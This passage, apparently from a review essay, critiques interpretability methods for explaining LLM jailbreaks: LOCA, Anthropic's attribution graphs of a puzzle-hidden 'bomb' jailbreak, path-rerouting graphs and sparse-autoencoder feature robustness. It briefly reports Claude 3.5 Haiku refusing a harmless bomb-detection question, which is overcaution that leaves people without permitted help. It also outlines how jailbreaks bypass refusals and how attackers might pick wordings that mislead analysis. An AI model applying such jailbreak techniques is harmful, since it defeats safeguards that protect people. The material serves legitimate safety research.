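The explanation at layer 3 is much harder to accept. Kumar and Ahuja read the first change as a sign that the model treated fabricating an answer as harmless, because the prompt told it to make things up when it lacked knowledge. But the feature responds to generic text, so that reading comes from the word in the prompt rather than from the feature. The last change makes even less sense, because it strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions and the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja say they have probably misinterpreted this feature.

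That admission also raises doubts about the labels in the other rows. Changing the feature had the desired effect on the output, so the intervention did not reveal that the label was wrong. The researchers noticed only because the label contradicted the result. They would have missed a wrong label that fit their explanation, and "requests for code" at layer 11 could be one. To check a label, researchers would have to change the feature in other prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

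At both layers, LOCA changed the "assistant" token and the same punctuation mark near the end of the prompt, so the two explanations match on location. At least in this case, the method seems more reliable at locating the decisive information than at interpreting it.

Either list may also be longer than necessary. LOCA never checks whether later changes have made an earlier one unnecessary, and at least one of the five changes at layer 3 may well be. Researchers could test this with little computation by undoing each change in turn, as they do when pruning an adversarial suffix.

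### The first word of the reply

LOCA relies on the first reply token, so it fails when the jailbroken reply and the refusal begin with the same word. This happened in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2 (5.5%), mostly with a few types of jailbreak. For example, some prompts ask for two answers, and the model refuses in the first and complies in the second. The KL divergence is then close to zero from the start, so there is almost nothing for LOCA to correct, even though the model goes on to give a harmful answer.

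A matching first word is also weak evidence of a refusal, since plenty of helpful replies begin with "I". Kumar and Ahuja therefore generated full replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks and had a classifier judge them. LOCA left fewer harmful replies than the two earlier methods at every layer. But they ran this test after all 20 changes, not after the six or eight that had restored the first word, so we don't know how often those six or eight, which are supposed to be the explanation, produce a complete refusal.

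### Attribution graphs

LOCA finds features whose restoration changes the reply, but not how they influence one another. An attribution graph tries to show this for one output token. Its nodes are the features active at each token position, and its edges estimate how much one feature contributes to another. A common formula for the weight of an edge from feature i to feature j is

w_ij = a_i · ∂u_j/∂a_i

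where a_i is the strength of feature i and u_j is the total input to feature j. This is gradient times input again, applied between two parts of the model instead of between a word and the output. The features never reproduce the model's activations exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which stand for whatever the features leave out.

The best-known graph of a jailbreak comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a collection of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in a puzzle and asked how to make one. Haiku solved the puzzle, started to give instructions and then refused in the next sentence. According to the graph, the model assembled the word piece by piece and could recognise the request only after it had written the word in its reply. By then it had begun a sentence of instructions,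 and the pull towards a grammatical ending delayed the refusal. Chua and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by quite different methods.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the cases they published are the successes.

A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a variant of the jailbreak that failed. The prompt spelled the word out letter by letter, and Haiku refused at once, although the researchers had expected this prompt to fall somewhere between the plain request and the successful jailbreak. In the graph for the refusal, features for "bomb" led to features for harmful requests, as expected, but the researchers found no feature specific to *making* a bomb, and the word "make" had hardly any influence.

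If that explanation was right, changing the verb shouldn't matter. The researchers replaced "make" with "detect", which turned the prompt into a harmless safety question, and Haiku still refused. It declined to give advice about "creating explosives", which the prompt hadn't requested. Haiku answered the same question when the word was written normally or hidden in the original puzzle, so the spelling had made it more likely to refuse. The researchers say they wouldn't have thought to look for this without the graph.

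The graph didn't explain why the spelling had this effect. The "bomb" feature couldn't be the whole cause, since it was more active on an ordinary question about detecting bombs, which Haiku answered. When the researchers traced the harmful-request features back to earlier nodes, they mostly found error nodes. They speculate that the spelling resembles jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would support this.

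They had more success with the word "creating". A second graph suggested that Haiku had already begun a refusal, which had to name something harmful, so it combined "bomb" with a typical harmful activity. To test this, they multiplied the refusal features by −10, and the sentence continued with "bomb detection" instead. When they did the same to the features for saying "bomb", the model declined to identify or detect specific people. Both results fit the graph, although this scaling takes the features far outside their normal range. The results also show that the reason a model gives for refusing can depend on the sentence it has already started.

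The argument that no feature for making bombs was involved depends on the features' labels, which were a problem here too. A few features seemed to be about making bombs, judging by the examples displayed with the graph, but those examples came from too narrow a set of texts. When the researchers tried other prompts, one of these features responded just as strongly to usernames and computer code containing "bomb". Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and the evidence that labels can mislead is a good reason to do so.

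### Graphs of a smaller model

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* applies a similar method to Llama-2-7B. It compares the attribution graph for a harmless prompt with the one for an attack and measures how much the strongest paths change. The paper calls this change path rerouting.

The correlation of 0.461 between rerouting and attack success covers only the model's first six layers, and it is uncertain because so few attacks succeeded. When the researchers included the first sixteen layers, the correlation fell to 0.213, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.258). The rerouting values for the same prompts at the two depths were also practically unrelated (r = −0.059), so the sixteen-layer graphs didn't simply add detail to the six-layer ones.

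The paper attributes the drop to layers where the features reconstruct the model poorly, but two of these layers are among the first six. The features account for only 21% of the variation in layer 3 and 44% in layer 5, according to the paper's results, so it's hard to see why anyone should trust the shorter graphs. The paper also reports that its graphs match the model's output almost perfectly, with a KL divergence of 0.0014, but the divergence rises to 46.96 without the error nodes. Error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so a close match that includes them is no evidence that the features are good.

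Another problem is that the harmless prompt and the attack contain different requests. One pair compares a question about cooking techniques with an attack that moves from cooking to explosives. A change in the paths could come from the new topic, the harm or the jailbreak technique. In a second set of 500 pairs with unrelated topics, the two graphs in each pair shared no paths, and the rerouting score was zero for every pair.

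The researchers also tried to restore refusal in the four successful attacks by removing the three features that had increased most. This failed every time, and they conclude that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features. They may be right, but LOCA restored the start of a refusal in a different Llama model with a handful of changes. LOCA chose features by their estimated effect on the output, whereas the researchers chose them by how active they had become, and a very active feature may have little influence on the reply. The three features also made up only about 15% of the new activity.

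### Ordinary errors on benchmarks

Graphs can also describe mistakes that have nothing to do with safety. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied errors on four benchmarks, mostly by Qwen3-0.6B. For each error, they identified the first wrong token and a better alternative, then explained the difference between the model's scores for the two:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(better token)

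They traced this difference back through the layers with a modified form of gradient times input. Their nodes are whole activations rather than named features, so the method needs no sparse autoencoder and can handle much longer prompts, which averaged more than 12,000 tokens on one benchmark. It also avoids wrong labels, but only because it doesn't identify what a node represents.

In one example, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the model wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against writing one, but it did so only in the larger Qwen3-4B, not in Qwen3-0.6B. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

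On the three benchmarks covering instructions, coding and the use of software tools, scores for the input tokens explained most errors. In mathematics, many errors remained unexplained even with a graph. For example, after calculating that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4, the model produced 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Such an error presumably arises in the calculation itself rather than from any word in the prompt.

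Tan and colleagues judged by eye whether a set of scores explained an error they already knew about, so "explained" may often mean only "plausible". Masking gives better evidence, because hiding about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to make the model drop the wrong token. However, the analysis covered only favourable cases, in which replacing a single token would correct the answer. Only 17% to 41% of the errors on each benchmark passed this and the other filters.

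They also report that the scores shift in the right direction in larger models that avoid an error. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores roughly add up to Δℓ, which is negative when a model prefers the better token, so some of that model's scores have to be lower.

### Features that change when the model hardly does

The main objection to explanations based on sparse autoencoders is that their features may be too unstable to explain anything. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for single tokens that would change the features of a short text as much as possible. They compared the k most active features before and after the change:

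overlap = (number of features in both lists) / k

In Gemma-2-9B, replacing or adding one token reduced the feature overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. Other one-token changes nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. When Li and colleagues tried to switch off particular features, they succeeded about 90% of the time.

Yet probes trained on the same models' activations could still identify what the text was about. The share of harmful prompts that a probe missed rose by at most 2.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the autoencoders, not the models.

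This conclusion goes somewhat too far. An autoencoder computes its features only from the model's activations, so the features can't change unless the activations do. The probes show only that one broad property, such as harmfulness, remained. The rest of the activation may have changed considerably, and some of the new features may describe the new token correctly.

Unoptimised changes did less damage, but replacing a word with a synonym still left only 66% to 73% of the most active features in place. These replacements never switched any of the individual features that Li and colleagues tracked, but they had picked the most and least active ones, which are presumably the hardest to switch by accident.

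Testing each change by intervention answers part of the objection for LOCA. Even if a feature is unstable, changing it in this prompt moved the model towards refusal, so it can't be irrelevant to the reply. The same is true of the features that Anthropic's researchers suppressed, but not of the untested edges in a graph. Researchers also can't learn much from intervening on an error node when they don't know what it contains.

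But the last change at layer 3 showed that the intervention tests a direction in the model's activations, not the name attached to it. LOCA also had tens of millions of possible changes to choose from in the firearms case, because the autoencoder had over 125,000 features and the prompt had hundreds of tokens. With so many options, a search might find a few changes that restore refusal even if the features had no meaning. Running LOCA with the same number of random directions would test this. If it then needed many more changes to restore refusal, the features would explain part of LOCA's success.

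The intervention also tests only one wording of the jailbreak. A slightly different role-play prompt might get the same harmful answer about the tea, but LOCA could list different features for it. An attacker might even choose a wording that produces a harmless-looking list, since Li and colleagues found suitable tokens by automated search. Kumar and Ahuja don't report rerunning LOCA on reworded jailbreaks. For a first test, it would be enough to replace a few words with synonyms, check that the jailbreak still works, and run LOCA again. If the same features came up each time, they would probably explain the jailbreak; otherwise, they would explain only one wording of it.
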